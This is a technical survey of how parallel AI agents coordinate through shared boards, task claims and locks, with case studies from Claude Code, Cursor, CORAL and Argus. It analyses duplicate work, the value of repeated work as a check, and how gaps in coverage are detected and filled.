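In Han and Zhang's algorithm, the chosen agents act one after another, and each sees what the previous one wrote. This avoids races but loses the time that parallel work would save. Hearsay-II also gave up parallel work to avoid races, but its programs nominated themselves instead of waiting to be chosen.

The agents also have no memory of their own, so each one reads the whole board every time it acts. To keep the board short, a cleaner agent deletes messages it judges useless or redundant. Deleting messages is riskier here than it would be in Web2BigTable, where workers keep their own histories. If the cleaner deletes a useful message, every agent loses it, including the one that wrote it.

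Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, has a feature called agent teams that lets workers choose tasks from a shared list. Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions* calls the orchestrator the lead and the workers teammates. The lead creates the list and can assign a task to a particular teammate, or a teammate that has finished its task can claim the next one. Each task is marked as pending, in progress or completed. The software locks files during a claim so that two teammates can't take the same task.

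A task on the list can also depend on others. In the company example, joining the tables would depend on all 25 pairs, and nobody could claim that task until they were complete. The software would then unblock it automatically. Users can attach a script that runs when a teammate marks a task complete and rejects the change if, say, the program's tests fail.

Anthropic gives another reason to keep workers on for several tasks. A teammate that moves one part of a large program to a new framework learns how that part fits together and can use that knowledge in its next task, while a subagent that stops after one task loses it. But a teammate's context fills up over time, which is one of the problems that splitting the work was meant to solve.

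Workers can also claim work from a queue without seeing each other's progress in the meantime. Lange, Grillotti and colleagues (2026), in *The Agentic Scientist*, describe a system from the company Sakana AI that runs machine learning experiments. Its workers lease research cycles from a queue, and the system has a fixed number of cycles to spend. A cycle has four stages:

1. The worker reads the shared memory and the other workers' latest conclusions.
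2. One agent writes a hypothesis, a plan and a list of checks that the result must pass, without running anything.
3. A different agent writes the code and runs the experiment.
4. The worker publishes its conclusions to the others.

Each worker keeps its logs and code in its own folder. Workers share only between cycles, which keeps reading to a minimum and prevents the board from distracting them in the middle of an experiment. But two workers that start at about the same time can't see each other's ideas, so both can test the same hypothesis. The lease doesn't prevent this because it covers a share of the budget, not a topic.

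Lange and colleagues archive and clear the shared memory at regular intervals, keeping only the best program so far, so that old conclusions don't bias later cycles.

### A board that outlives its agents

These boards mostly serve agents working at the same time on one job. In *The Agent Board*, Hunt, Nguyen and Gill (2026) describe one for jobs with long waits, such as an hour-long data import or an approval from someone who has left for the day. Their company, Corvic AI, uses it in its product.

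The Agent Board is a table with one row per task. Software acts on a few exact fields, including the topic, the status and the assigned agents. Another field holds free text that only language models interpret. To wait for something, an agent writes in this field what it is waiting for and what it will do next. It then sets a watch on the row and ends its turn, so it doesn't run while it waits. When another agent or a person posts to the row, the software sends the waiting agent a message, which starts its next turn.

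An agent can also post a task for a type of agent, such as one that can use a computer, without naming a specific agent. A system agent called the Board Keeper then creates a suitable worker and puts its name in the row. The worker can't see the conversation of the agent that posted the task, so the row has to contain the whole brief.

The Board Keeper also passes on news from parts of the system that aren't agents. When a data import ends, the Keeper reads the board and decides which agents were waiting for it, even if they described the import in different words. Because an import could end just before an agent starts to watch for it, the Keeper rereads the board whenever an agent sets a new watch.

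Hunt and colleagues tested the cost of waiting in a simulation, with one small model playing every agent. These are the average tokens per task for jobs of different lengths:

| Way of waiting | 10 minutes | 1 hour | 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent checks every 15 minutes and keeps its full history | 273 | 925 | 152,025 |
| Agent checks every 15 minutes and sees only the current status | 198 | 626 | 11,881 |
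| Script watches the job and calls the agent once | 203 | 204 | 212 |
| Agent Board | 915 | 922 | 923 |

The number of tokens the board uses doesn't depend on how long the job takes, but a simple script does the same with less than a quarter of the tokens. The extra tokens go to the agent's note and the Keeper's reading. With the board, agents can describe what they are waiting for in ordinary language, and other agents and people can read the record. Someone who only needs to know when one job ends is better off with the script.

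In another simulation, the Keeper found the right waiting agent for 241 of 250 events and missed the other nine. It never woke the wrong agent. Delivery depends on the Keeper's judgement, and an agent whose event it misses may wait forever. Hunt and colleagues therefore go too far when they list the delivery of events that finished before the watch began among the board's guarantees.

The notes that agents leave for themselves can also fail. In one test, an agent moving database tables had to stop and wait, then resume from its own note and answer four questions about the work. After 200 tables, it got all four right in only 1 of 20 runs. Most of the failed notes left out only the number of tables moved so far. When the instructions listed the four facts to record, all 20 runs succeeded. The agent also had to read only about 640 tokens to resume, compared with 8,308 for its full history.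 In the same way, an orchestrator can state what each entry on a shared board must contain, as it does for the output format in a brief.

The Agent Board has no protection against races, so two agents can claim the same task. Each post replaces the whole row, so if two agents update a row at once, one update is lost. A worker that dies leaves its row marked in progress indefinitely. Two agents can also end up waiting for each other, and the software can't detect this because the reasons for waiting are in free text.

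Hunt and colleagues rely on written instructions to prevent these problems. In one set of instructions, only a planning agent may assign tasks. They say exclusive claims are the obvious first rule to enforce in software, and that this would take only a compare-and-set on the assigned-agents field. That would settle who owns a task, but freeing a dead worker's task would still require a lease.

A status can also be wrong without a race condition. In their records from a working system, three of the 16 tasks handed to workers ended in errors, but the board listed all three as done. The system marked each task as done when its worker stopped, whatever the reason.

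### What a board costs

The most predictable drawback of a shared board is the number of tokens workers use to read it. Suppose each of the five workers checks the whole board before starting each of its ten companies. The finished board has five tables of 3,000 tokens, so it averages about 7,500 tokens during the work. Ten checks then add 75,000 tokens per worker, not far below the 100,000 it reads in search results and web pages. With ten workers and a hundred companies, each worker would read about 150,000 tokens from the board, so doubling the task quadruples the total tokens used to read it.

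A system can avoid most of this by letting workers read the checklist without the tables, which might take a few hundred tokens. It is unclear how far Web2BigTable does this, because Huang and colleagues write in one place that each worker reads only the part relevant to its subtask and in another that workers see the whole board. Han and Zhang's agents read the whole board, yet their system used the second-fewest tokens among the multi-agent systems they compared on a mathematics test. Their boards are short, though, with at most four rounds of messages.

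Agents that keep reacting to each other's entries also raise the cost, and locks don't prevent this, because every write is valid. Anthropic recommends deciding in advance when the work should stop. The system can stop at a time limit, after a certain number of rounds without new findings, or when an agent assigned to judge the board decides it contains a good enough answer.

Stale entries are harder to measure. Anthropic warns that teammates in Claude Code sometimes finish a task without marking it complete, which blocks every task that depends on it. It advises users to check whether the work is done and correct the status, or to have the lead remind the teammate. A lease wouldn't fix this, because it would expire and another teammate would repeat the finished task. A teammate should therefore post its result and mark the task complete in the same operation, so that one can't happen without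 the other.

Updating a board more often keeps it current but can overload other parts of the system. *An Accidental Blackboard* (Edwards-Alexander, 2026) describes how ten engineers at the consultancy Thoughtworks used AI agents to build software for airlines to manage disrupted flights. The agents kept their plans in the same repository as the code, and the engineers had told them to save and share changes continually. When one agent marked a line of a plan as in progress, another would see this and leave that line alone. After the first agent finished, the other could also read notes on how it had done the work.

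The engineers hadn't planned this, and Edwards-Alexander doubts that they could reliably make it happen again. It also didn't last, because each shared change triggered automatic builds and tests, and the frequent changes overloaded them. The engineers switched to sharing larger pieces of finished work, so the agents no longer got regular news about each other's progress. Edwards-Alexander concludes that the board should be separate from the code repository, so that a status change can reach the other agents without setting off a build.

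### Cursor's trouble with locks

Waiting for locks can slow agents more than reading the workboard does. The best-known case comes from Cursor, a company that makes an AI code editor. In early 2026 it published two accounts of an experiment in which large numbers of agents built a web browser. At first the agents had equal status and used a shared file to see what others were doing, claim tasks and update their progress. Each agent had to lock the file before changing it.

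Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* reports that twenty agents slowed to the throughput of two or three and spent most of their time waiting. Lin's *Towards self-driving codebases* puts the figure at one to three. Neither account explains how Cursor measured throughput, so these are probably rough estimates. Agents held locks for too long or forgot to release them. Some tried to take a lock they already held, and others changed the file without locking it. More detailed instructions didn't help.

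A simple calculation suggests how long the agents held the lock. Only one agent can hold it at a time, so the largest number of agents that can work at full speed is

agents = time for one cycle of work / time holding the lock in each cycle.

If an agent's cycle takes six minutes and it holds the lock for two of them, a fourth agent adds no throughput. A limit of two or three agents implies that each agent held the lock for a third to half of its cycle. If a tool locked the file only for the write, perhaps 0.05 seconds in a two-minute cycle, the same calculation would give a limit of 2,400 agents. Cursor's figures are a good reason not to let a model decide when to take and release a lock, but they are weak evidence about tools that handle locking automatically.

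Cursor then switched to optimistic concurrency control, which let agents read the file freely but made a write fail if the file had changed since the agent last read it. This removed much of the waiting, but the agents still got confused. They also chose small, safe changes and avoided difficult problems, because no agent was responsible for the whole project. Atomic claims wouldn't have solved that, since an agent could still claim one easy task after another.

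Cursor's final design returned to isolated workers. Planning agents create the tasks and workers carry them out, each in its own copy of the code and without communicating with other workers. When a worker finishes, the system sends the planner that requested the task a report on what the worker did, any concerns and any unexpected findings. At its peak, the system recorded about 1,000 code changes an hour.

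Cursor also removed an agent that checked and merged everyone's work, because hundreds of workers had to wait for it. The company accepted that workers would sometimes edit the same file and let them resolve the conflicts themselves.

Cursor changed the roles and instructions along the way, so this history isn't a controlled test of shared boards. It also used models such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, which several newer generations have since replaced. Newer models may be less likely to forget a lock, but they would still have to wait for one another if each held the lock while deciding what to do.

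### What current products do

Claude Code's agent teams come closest to a shared workboard among Anthropic's and OpenAI's coding products. Anthropic still labels them experimental and leaves them off by default. A shared task list shows which teammate has claimed each task, while teammates exchange findings by direct message. Each teammate also sends its final answer to the lead agent. Anthropic suggests three to five teammates for most jobs, with five or six tasks each, so that the lead can reassign work if a teammate gets stuck.

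Teammates share one set of files, so Anthropic tells users to give each teammate different files to work on. For agents that work outside a team, Claude Code can create a worktree, a second working copy of the code that an agent can change without affecting the others.

Projects, a separate feature, is meant for a stream of related tasks. The user hands over the tasks in one conversation, and Claude runs them as parallel sessions in the cloud. According to Anthropic, these sessions share code repositories, instructions and memory. They don't need a common list for claiming tasks, because Claude starts and tracks the sessions from that conversation.

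OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, also works mainly through a central agent. OpenAI's *Subagents* describes how Codex starts several agents in parallel and collects their results in one response. Each agent works in its own thread, a conversation that the user can open in some versions of Codex to check progress. According to OpenAI's *Codex app features*, the desktop app can also find and continue an earlier thread on a related subject. It creates a separate background thread only if the user explicitly asks for one. The list of threads gives the user an overview of the work, but results from parallel agents go back to the main thread.

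Codex also uses worktrees to separate parallel tasks in the same project, as OpenAI's *Worktrees* explains. OpenAI recommends starting with jobs that mostly involve reading, such as exploring code or summarising documents, and taking more care when several agents write code. Worktrees stop agents from overwriting each other's files, but as with the Lean proofs, the changes can still conflict when the copies are merged.

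## Why do parallel workers repeat one another's work, and what prevents it?

Two workers can write the same function even when each has its own copy of the files. This is duplicate work, which means doing what another worker has done or is doing without intending to check it. Some of it happens by chance. The rest has several causes, and a remedy for one may not fix another. For example, a clearer brief doesn't help sixteen workers who are all stuck on the same bug.

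### How much overlap chance produces

Suppose a question has 100 useful sources and five workers look for them without coordinating. Each reads 30 of the 100, picked at random. A worker misses any given source 70 percent of the time, so all five miss it with probability 0.7⁵, or about 17 percent. Together they cover about 83 sources and leave about 17 unread. About 67 of their 150 reads, or 45 percent, are repeats. If an orchestrator gave each worker a separate list of 20, they would cover all 100 sources with 100 reads.

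Adding workers makes the waste worse:

| Workers | Reads | Sources covered | Share of reads that are repeats | New sources from the last worker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 30 | 0% | 30 |
| 2 | 60 | 51 | 15% | 21 |
| 5 | 150 | 83 | 45% | 7 |
| 10 | 300 | 97 | 68% | 1 |

Real overlap is usually worse because some sources are much easier to find than others. Suppose 20 of the 100 sources rank high in search results, and each worker has a 90 percent chance of reading each of those and a 15 percent chance of reading each of the other 80. Each worker still reads 30 sources on average, but five workers together now cover only about 65, and 57 percent of their reads are repeats. On average, each worker uses 18 reads on popular sources that most of the others also read, which leaves only 12 for the 80 obscure sources, where a read is most likely to find something new.

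Rewording a search often doesn't get around this. *ITER* (2026) covers 26,482 recorded runs of single search agents, in which each search returned ten documents. On average, the second search in a run returned 7.6 documents the agent hadn't seen, while searches from the eighth on returned 3.9. If one agent that knows what it has already searched for keeps getting the same pages, several agents that don't know about each other will probably do no better.

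Counting repeated page visits can overstate the waste, though, because two workers may read different parts of the same document. In *TRACE*, Zhou, Xiong and Tan (2026) compared up to 16 separate runs of a search agent on each of 830 questions. When two runs visited the same document, they saw different text 74 percent of the time, since an agent usually opens or searches only part of a long document.

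### Two measurements and what they count

In *Supporting Our AI Overlords*, Liu, Ponnapalli and colleagues (2025) measured repetition in database work. They had GPT-4o-mini make 50 independent attempts at each question in BIRD, a benchmark in which the model answers by writing a database query. A database carries out a query as a series of steps, such as scanning a table, filtering its rows and joining it to another table. The researchers broke the 50 sets of steps for each question into pieces and counted the distinct ones. Often fewer than 10 to 20 percent of the pieces were distinct, so each distinct piece appeared at least five to ten times on average.

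All 50 attempts worked on the same question, so this is close to the most repetition to expect. Workers with different subtasks should overlap less. The repetition Liu and colleagues measured is also unusually easy to remove, because the database could compute each shared piece of a query once and reuse the result, though the model would still use tokens to write each query.

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compares single agents with four multi-agent designs. It reports the lowest redundancy, 0.41, for workers under an orchestrator and the highest, 0.50, for agents that debate with one another. Isolated agents without an orchestrator have a redundancy of 0.48.

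These numbers are hard to interpret because Kim and colleagues define redundancy in two ways. In one place it is the average similarity of the agents' outputs, calculated from embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. In another it is the share of subtasks that more than one agent performed. The two measures can differ widely. If one worker lists the directors of ten banks and another lists the directors of ten airlines, their outputs look alike although neither repeated the other's work. So 0.41 may not mean that workers duplicated 41 percent of the subtasks.

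Kim and colleagues also give only one figure per design for all six benchmarks, so readers can't tell which tasks cause the most repetition. The gap between the orchestrated workers (0.41 ± 0.06) and the isolated agents (0.48 ± 0.09) is too small to show that an orchestrator reduces duplicate work.

### The same brief or the same first move

Vague briefs are the simplest cause of repeated work. Anthropic found that vague briefs could lead subagents to overlap, as they did on the semiconductor shortage, or to run exactly the same searches. Clear boundaries between tasks prevent this only if the orchestrator knows where to put them.

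Workers can also overlap because copies of one model tend to start a task in the same way. In *Beyond Parallel Sampling*, Murali, Coelho and colleagues (2026) ran four copies of a search agent on each question and found that their first searches were often nearly identical. Later searches build on what the first one returned, so they stayed similar too. For one question, the copies had to find the number of the NASA award that supported a particular author's work. All four put every name in the question into one search, found the same wrong number in a different paper, and ran out of steps without finding the right one.

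To reduce repetition, DivInit has the model write 16 possible first searches in a single reply. Ordinary software then picks the four whose words differ most and starts one copy from each. On questions that require several linked facts, this raised the share that at least one copy answered correctly by 2.8 to 7.4 percentage points, depending on the model. Increasing the randomness of the model's choices helped ordinary copies a little, but they still did worse than DivInit. Choosing varied searches at later steps as well added almost nothing.

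This probably works because a model that writes 16 searches in one reply can see the earlier ones as it writes each new one, whereas separate copies can't see what the others are about to search for. An orchestrator that writes all its briefs in one reply has the same advantage. Murali and colleagues tested only models with at most 12 billion parameters, so the effect may differ in the much larger models that most products use.

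However, larger models do make similar choices on longer jobs. *Athanor* (2026) describes four agents running Claude Opus 5.5 that spent 104 hours training a small language model to score as high as possible on a set of tests. Each agent had its own server and could read the others' workspaces, results and logs. Within the first hour, each had put together its own mixture of training data, and the same public dataset supplied 76 to 87 percent of the public data in every mixture. The agents' first full training runs on these mixtures then took 4.4 to 8.5 hours each.

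The agents later tried two lines of work with other data, but both scored lower, and the agents dropped each after one round of experiments. No experiment compared two datasets with everything else held equal, so the four agents may have picked the best dataset or only the most obvious one.

Similar models may not be the main reason for convergence in every kind of task. *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) attributes convergence among agents that come up with ideas together mostly to how the agents are connected and influence one another. If so, a board that shows every worker the first idea posted could make their ideas more alike.

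### A late finding and an unread claim

Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Stateless Language Agents*, traced in detail how two agents repeated each other's work although they shared their results. The agents were part of CORAL, an earlier system in which parallel agents choose their own experiments and can read a shared log of attempts and notes. Their task was to rewrite libexpat, a library that reads XML files, in assembly language. An automatic evaluator scored each attempt. Four agents made 290 attempts in all, and the overlap was between two of them, A and B:

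| Minutes | Attempt | Agent | Starting point | Change | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97 | A | 92 | Reject undeclared namespace prefixes | 8.42 |
| 6 | 101 | A | 97 | Reject duplicate attribute names | 8.74 |
| 8 | 102 | B | 97 | Reject duplicate attribute names | 8.74 |
| 16 | 104 | A | 101 | Check reserved prefixes | 9.79 |
| 19 | 107 | B | 102 | Check reserved prefixes | 9.79 |

Attempt 97 was the best so far, and B took it as its new starting point. Both agents then chose to add the same check, which makes the parser reject an XML file if two attributes that look different have the same name once it expands their prefixes. A submitted its version first, and B submitted a nearly identical one two minutes later, with a helper function of the same name called at the same point in the program. B had read the shared log only at the start of its session, before A had submitted anything.

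Both agents noticed the overlap afterwards. A recorded it in the shared notes, and B filed its own result as an independent confirmation. Both also decided to work next on a set of reserved prefixes that XML files may not redefine. B posted a note claiming this job and said it did so to keep its teammates from repeating the work. But A had last checked the list of such notes before B posted this one. A did the same job and submitted it first, and B's version again got the same score.

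CORAL recorded both of B's attempts as improvements because it compares each attempt with that attempt's starting point rather than with the best score so far. Counting those labels alone would give four improvements when there were two.

To prevent the first overlap, A would have had to post what it was about to do, because it had no result to post when B read the log. In the second case, B posted its intention, but nothing made A read it. If the software had shown A any new claims just before A started its next experiment, A would probably have chosen a different one.

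An atomic claim is harder to use here than it was for a list of companies, because it works on entries that already exist and no one had listed these jobs in advance. Each agent thought of its own next step and could have described it in its own words, so the software might not have recognised two claims as the same job.

Shared notes can also cause duplicate work. In another CORAL run, which built a compiler for the programming language Lua, one agent found an old note about a text-formatting feature missing from the best current program. It restored the feature and raised the score from 88.46 to 89.01. A second agent, which had begun its session before that result appeared, read the same note and restored the feature to its own copy. A third agent later did the same, and neither of them improved on 89.01.

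### One bug that stops every worker

*Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (Nicholas Carlini, February 2026) describes an experiment at Anthropic in which 16 Claude Opus 4.6 agents wrote a compiler from scratch without an orchestrator. A compiler translates source code into instructions that a processor can run. An agent claimed a job by adding a small text file, named after the job, to a shared folder. If two agents claimed the same job, the version control software forced the second to choose another.

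This worked while there were hundreds of failing tests, since each agent could pick a different one. Once 99 percent of the tests passed, each agent worked on getting a different open-source program, such as the database SQLite, to compile. The agents then got stuck on the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. Because the kernel is one huge program, every agent ran into the same bug, fixed it and then overwrote the others' changes, so sixteen agents were no better than one.

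Claims could do little to prevent this. An agent that found the bug already claimed had no other bug to work on, because no agent could see the later bugs until this one was fixed.

Carlini solved the problem by changing the test. GCC, an established compiler already known to compile the kernel correctly, now compiled most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, and the agents' compiler handled the rest. If the kernel worked, the bug wasn't in those remaining files. If it failed, the agent could give some of them back to GCC and try again to narrow down which file was responsible.

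Suppose the new compiler mishandles 20 files and each of the 16 agents ends up with one of them at random. Without communicating, they would together be working on about 11 different bugs instead of one. Claims would then be useful again, because an agent that found its bug taken could draw another set of files. The method only finds bugs that show up in one file on its own, so the agents needed another technique for pairs of files that failed only together.

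Carlini could split the job because a correct compiler already existed. An orchestrator facing a single bottleneck that it can't split may do better to assign one worker to it and leave the others idle, or to have each worker try a different approach.

The agents also repeated work from earlier sessions. They began each session with no memory of previous ones, and Carlini found that they often rewrote functions that already existed in the program. He assigned one agent to find and merge these duplicates, which reduces the code to maintain but doesn't recover the tokens used to write them.

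### An Advisor that assigns different experiments

The agents in both CORAL and the compiler project chose their own jobs. Zhang and colleagues built a system, called SLA after the title of their paper, in which an orchestrator does the choosing. They call the orchestrator the Advisor. The system works in rounds:

1. Software summarises the results so far for the Advisor, grouped by the kind of idea. It separates ideas that ran correctly but didn't help from attempts that failed because of a programming error.
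2. The Advisor reads this summary and the best program so far, then writes one concrete experiment for each worker. There are normally three workers.
3. Each worker makes three attempts at its experiment in its own workspace. It sees its assignment, its current version of the program and feedback on its last attempt.
4. A separate evaluator scores every attempt, and the software records the result.

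The agents are "stateless", meaning that none carries its conversation over to the next round or attempt. The software keeps the record and gives each agent the part it needs.

In one task, the Advisor's instructions let it put several workers on one bottleneck instead of spreading them evenly, if it gives a reason and keeps their approaches distinct. The summary also makes the Advisor less likely to abandon an idea because of a single failed attempt.

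To test the assignments, Zhang and colleagues saved the state of a run at two points in each of two tasks. One task was libexpat. The other was to make a small program run in as few processor cycles as possible. They then continued from each point for another 100 million tokens, with and without assignments. Without them, the Advisor still ran, but the software withheld its proposals and told the workers to try something on their own. Each result is an average of three runs:

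| Task and starting point | Progress with assignments | Progress without | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small program, after 100 million tokens | 25.7 cycles saved | 23.0 cycles saved | 10.5% |
| Small program, after 200 million tokens | 27.0 cycles saved | 14.7 cycles saved | 45.6% |
| libexpat, after 70 million tokens | 2.66 points gained | 0.42 points gained | 84.2% |
| libexpat, after 140 million tokens | 2.44 points gained | 1.16 points gained | 52.5% |

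The libexpat results are fairly convincing because the differences are much larger than the usual variation between runs. For the small program, the results with and without assignments overlap too much for three runs to show whether assignments make a difference.

Without assignments, the libexpat workers often chose the same job. In one round of the first run, the Advisor proposed three different jobs: namespaces, XML declarations and decoding special codes such as the one for an ampersand. The workers never saw these proposals, and all three built the decoder. None of them improved the score. In each of the other two runs, all three workers also chose the decoder. Later in the first run, two workers wrote a check for duplicate attributes, and their files were identical except for the name of one label.

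Some of the drop may come from losing good advice rather than from duplicate work, because the Advisor knows which ideas have already failed. Zhang and colleagues don't measure how often workers repeated one another's work or how much progress they lost by doing so. The workers in this test also couldn't see each other's work, so without the Advisor nothing kept them from repeating it. A system with a good shared board might lose less without an Advisor.

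In the two runs that Zhang and colleagues analysed, the Advisor assigned work using only 0.24 to 0.51 percent of the tokens and at most 2.3 percent of the money. But every task in their tests had an evaluator that could score attempts automatically. An orchestrator managing a research report has no such score, so it would have to judge for itself which lines of search were finished.

Other systems try to reduce overlap among workers that are already running. *ExComm* (2026) describes a module that checks all the parallel agents' plans for overlap after each step and tells particular agents how to change course. The system in *Argus* (2026) keeps a shared record of the evidence found so far and sends each searcher after a different missing piece. Both would catch overlap that appears after workers receive their briefs. In the libexpat trace, though, a comparison after each submission would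 have come too late to prevent the first duplicate.

### When repetition is a useful check

An orchestrator should sometimes give the same task to two workers, especially when there is no easier way to check the answer. For example, a worker that lists a company's directors can misread a page, and no automatic test will catch the mistake, but a second worker doing the task independently might. In the libexpat trace, B's "independent confirmation" had little value because the evaluator had already scored A's version.

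Voting is the most common form. Zhou and colleagues had agents answer hard search questions 16 times each and took the most frequent answer. Accuracy rose from 59.7 percent for a single run to 75.5 percent, and four runs were enough to reach 69.7 percent. At least one of the 16 runs was right on 90.9 percent of the questions, so the vote rejected a correct answer on about 15 percent of them.

A vote helps less if the runs all make the same mistake. If each run has a 20 percent chance of giving the right answer and a 50 percent chance of giving one particular wrong answer, every added run makes the wrong answer more likely to win.

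Zhou and colleagues also compared three versions of one model on a set of simpler questions, again with 16 runs each. They measured the overlap between two runs as the number of passages both runs retrieved, divided by the number that either retrieved:

| Version of the model | Overlap between runs | Accuracy of one run | Accuracy of a vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.50 | 29.5% | 42.6% |
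| Trained on examples of successful searches | 0.60 | 38.8% | 47.2% |
| Trained with reinforcement learning | 0.83 | 46.9% | 47.6% |

The model trained with reinforcement learning was the best searcher on its own but gained less than one point from voting, because its 16 runs mostly found the same passages. A smaller model showed the same pattern. A single run was right far more often after reinforcement learning, but across 16 runs the trained version found the right answer at least once on 52.1 percent of the questions, compared with 58.6 percent for the base version. Training that improves a single worker can therefore make several copies of it less useful as a check on one another.

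Kim and colleagues found that redundancy became slightly more helpful as the number of agents grew, and they estimated the benefit at about 5 percent for a team of four. That estimate isn't reliable because they multiplied raw values by a coefficient meant for standardised ones, which they warn against elsewhere in the paper. The effect is also no longer statistically significant once they correct for the number of effects they tested.

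For the list of fifty companies, the orchestrator could have a sixth worker recheck two companies from each block of ten, using annual filings instead of the investor pages. This adds about 20 percent to the searching. If one of the original workers had relied on an outdated directory that was wrong for half of the companies in its block, the recheck would catch at least one error there 78 percent of the time. But if the sixth worker relied on the same directory, its answers would match the wrong ones. The sixth worker's brief therefore has to name a different source, and it shouldn't include the original worker's answers.

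## How are coverage gaps noticed and filled?

A coverage gap is something the task required that no worker found or did, such as a director whom no worker listed. Rechecking a sample of rows finds wrong entries, but a missing row leaves nothing to check, so gaps are harder to notice than errors.

### Where gaps come from

Some items fall between two subtasks, as the PRO laptop chip could in the AMD example. The orchestrator can also leave out a whole category, so that no brief mentions it and every worker can finish its subtask perfectly without finding it.

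A worker can also miss items that its brief clearly covers. *Where Scientific Search Agents Fail* (2026) examined agents on 540 questions that each required a particular scientific paper. On 277 of the questions (51.3 percent), agents using keyword search answered wrongly and never opened the right paper, although it had appeared in their search results. In about half of these cases (143) the agent had filled its context, and in 110 it simply stopped.

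Long lists make such misses more likely. In *Breaking the Evaluation Paradox* (2026), agents had to list everything in a collection, such as all of Google's models on a public website, to identify targets from scrambled codes. Their success rate fell from 29.1 percent with four targets to 22.1 percent with 16, because missing a single target meant failing the task.

Other gaps come from subtasks that fail or end early. A worker may crash, or run out of steps after covering seven of its ten companies. The gap is easy to see if the worker reports it, but in Hunt and colleagues' records the board listed three failed tasks as done.

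Sources can also disagree. Suppose the annual filing and the company's website give different years for one director, and the worker enters one without noting the conflict. The table looks complete even though nobody has established which year is right.

### Checks that can reveal a gap

The easiest check is to look through the subtasks on the board for any that have no result. This covers only the subtasks the orchestrator listed, so it can't reveal a category the orchestrator left out or an item a worker missed.

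Web2BigTable's orchestrator also checks row counts, columns and consistency before it joins the workers' tables. Empty cells are easy to count, but a row count is useful only if the orchestrator knows how many rows to expect. Even then, a matching total doesn't show that the rows are correct. For the AMD processors, the system submitted about 334 rows, and the correct table has 331. But Huang and colleagues report a row F1 of 89, which implies that only about 296 rows were correct, so about 35 required rows were missing or had a mistake in their 12 columns. The concert table had 22 rows too many, yet its reported row F1 implies that about 23 of the required rows were missing or wrong. Counting each tour's rows separately would have made the check more useful.

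Workers can also notice gaps by reading one another's output. A worker researching the Eras Tour might see that another worker's table has no venues or skips a month, and adjust its own search. It can't repair the other table because it can write only in its own slot. Huang and colleagues describe workers adjusting in this way but don't count how often it happened. A worker with its own subtask to finish also has little reason to look for other workers' omissions.

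A dedicated gap-detection worker only looks for what the board is missing. There is some evidence that models are better suited to this than to writing a complete list in one go. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) tested the same knowledge in two ways. A model either had to produce every item that met a condition, such as all the words on a given list with a certain property, or judge one candidate at a time. Models from six families did worse at producing the full set. A gap-detection worker should therefore take candidates from an independent list, such as a fan site's tour calendar, and check each one against the board.

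In the concert case, the gap-detection worker seems to have started alongside the other seven. If it read the board only at the start, it found empty slots. It would do better to start last, or to read the board again after the others finish.

How the board presents the gaps also matters. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *SeekerGym*, gave agents the opening summary of a Wikipedia article and had them search for the rest of its passages, about 46 per article. All the agents had the same number of searches. The researchers varied what each agent saw of its progress: its full search history, only the passages found so far, or those passages in their places in the article with a "missing" label in every gap. These are the average shares of the passages found:

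| Model | Full history | Found passages only | Gaps marked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 27.5% | 41.0% | 57.6% |
| GPT-oss-120b | 24.2% | 38.5% | 52.8% |
| GPT-oss-20b | 30.2% | 42.5% | 50.8% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 26.1% | 37.9% | 42.2% |

The full history did worst, probably because repeated passages crowded the context. Marking the gaps helped every model, but the software could mark them only because it already had the article. A real board can mark gaps when the orchestrator knows the list in advance, as with the fifty companies, but it can't mark a missing item that nobody knows about, such as an unknown concert.

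### When a gap triggers a second round

Web2BigTable starts a second round when more than 10 percent of the rows are still missing, but doesn't specify whether this means 10 percent of the whole table or of each entity's rows. The correct concert table has 534 rows, so if the threshold applies to the whole table, the system could miss 53 of them without starting a second round. It returned 45 rows for the entire Reputation Stadium Tour, so it could miss a tour of that size. Applying the threshold to each tour would avoid this.

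A conflict can also start a second round. One WideSearch task asks for every paper on large models that ByteDance's Seed team or the Chinese company DeepSeek published between January 2023 and June 2025, with its date, title and main authors. If two records describe the same paper, the correct date is the date of its first submission to the preprint server arXiv. The correct table has about 130 rows, roughly 120 of them for Seed papers.

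Without learned rules, the orchestrator gave each of five workers a six-month period. The workers searched for both organisations at once, relied more on third-party listings than on the organisations' own pages, and left the conflicting dates unresolved.

With learned rules, four workers covered the Seed team's papers by period and one covered DeepSeek's. A sixth checked dates against arXiv and flagged eight papers whose dates on the publisher's page and on arXiv were more than 30 days apart. A seventh looked for duplicates and tidied the author lists. Before joining the tables, the orchestrator sent another worker to settle the eight flagged papers. The question already specified which date counts, so this worker may have had to establish whether the two records described the same paper.

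| Split | Rows submitted | Row F1 | Implied correct rows |
|---|---|---|---|
| By period | 67 | 41 | 40 |
| By organisation, with checks and a second round | 134 | 91 | 120 |

The second round explains only about 6 of the 50 points of difference in row F1, even if all eight dates were wrong before it and right afterwards. Most of the rest probably came from the split. The case is still useful because neither a checklist nor a row count would have caught the conflicts.

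Huang and colleagues describe three cases, two of which include a second round, but their formal algorithm ends when the orchestrator first joins the tables. They don't report how often second rounds happened across the 200 tasks or what those rounds added.

### Argus: searching only for missing evidence

*Argus* describes a system from the company MiroMind AI in which the orchestrator, called the Navigator, looks for gaps after every round. The Navigator first sends out workers, called Searchers, with differently worded versions of the question. Each Searcher works alone and returns its answer and a full record of its searches.

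The Navigator turns these records into a graph. Some nodes are findings, each with the web address of its source, and others are claims that the Searchers drew from those findings. Each link shows whether a node supports or contradicts a claim. If five Searchers cite the same page, the graph counts that page once, so repeated work doesn't look like independent confirmation.

The Navigator then labels each claim as supported, contradicted or unverified, and sends new Searchers after the weak points:

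- For an unverified claim, a Searcher looks for an independent source.
- For a contradicted claim, a Searcher looks for an authoritative source that could settle the dispute.
- For a part of the question that no claim addresses, a Searcher investigates that part directly.

Suppose the question is which museum employed a certain novelist's father. After the first round, two sources support the novelist's name, one page gives the father's name, and no source names his employer. The Navigator would send one Searcher to confirm the father's name and another to find his employer, and no Searcher would look for the novelist again. The rounds continue until the Navigator decides to stop or the budget runs out. The Navigator then clears its context and answers from the question and a summary of the graph.

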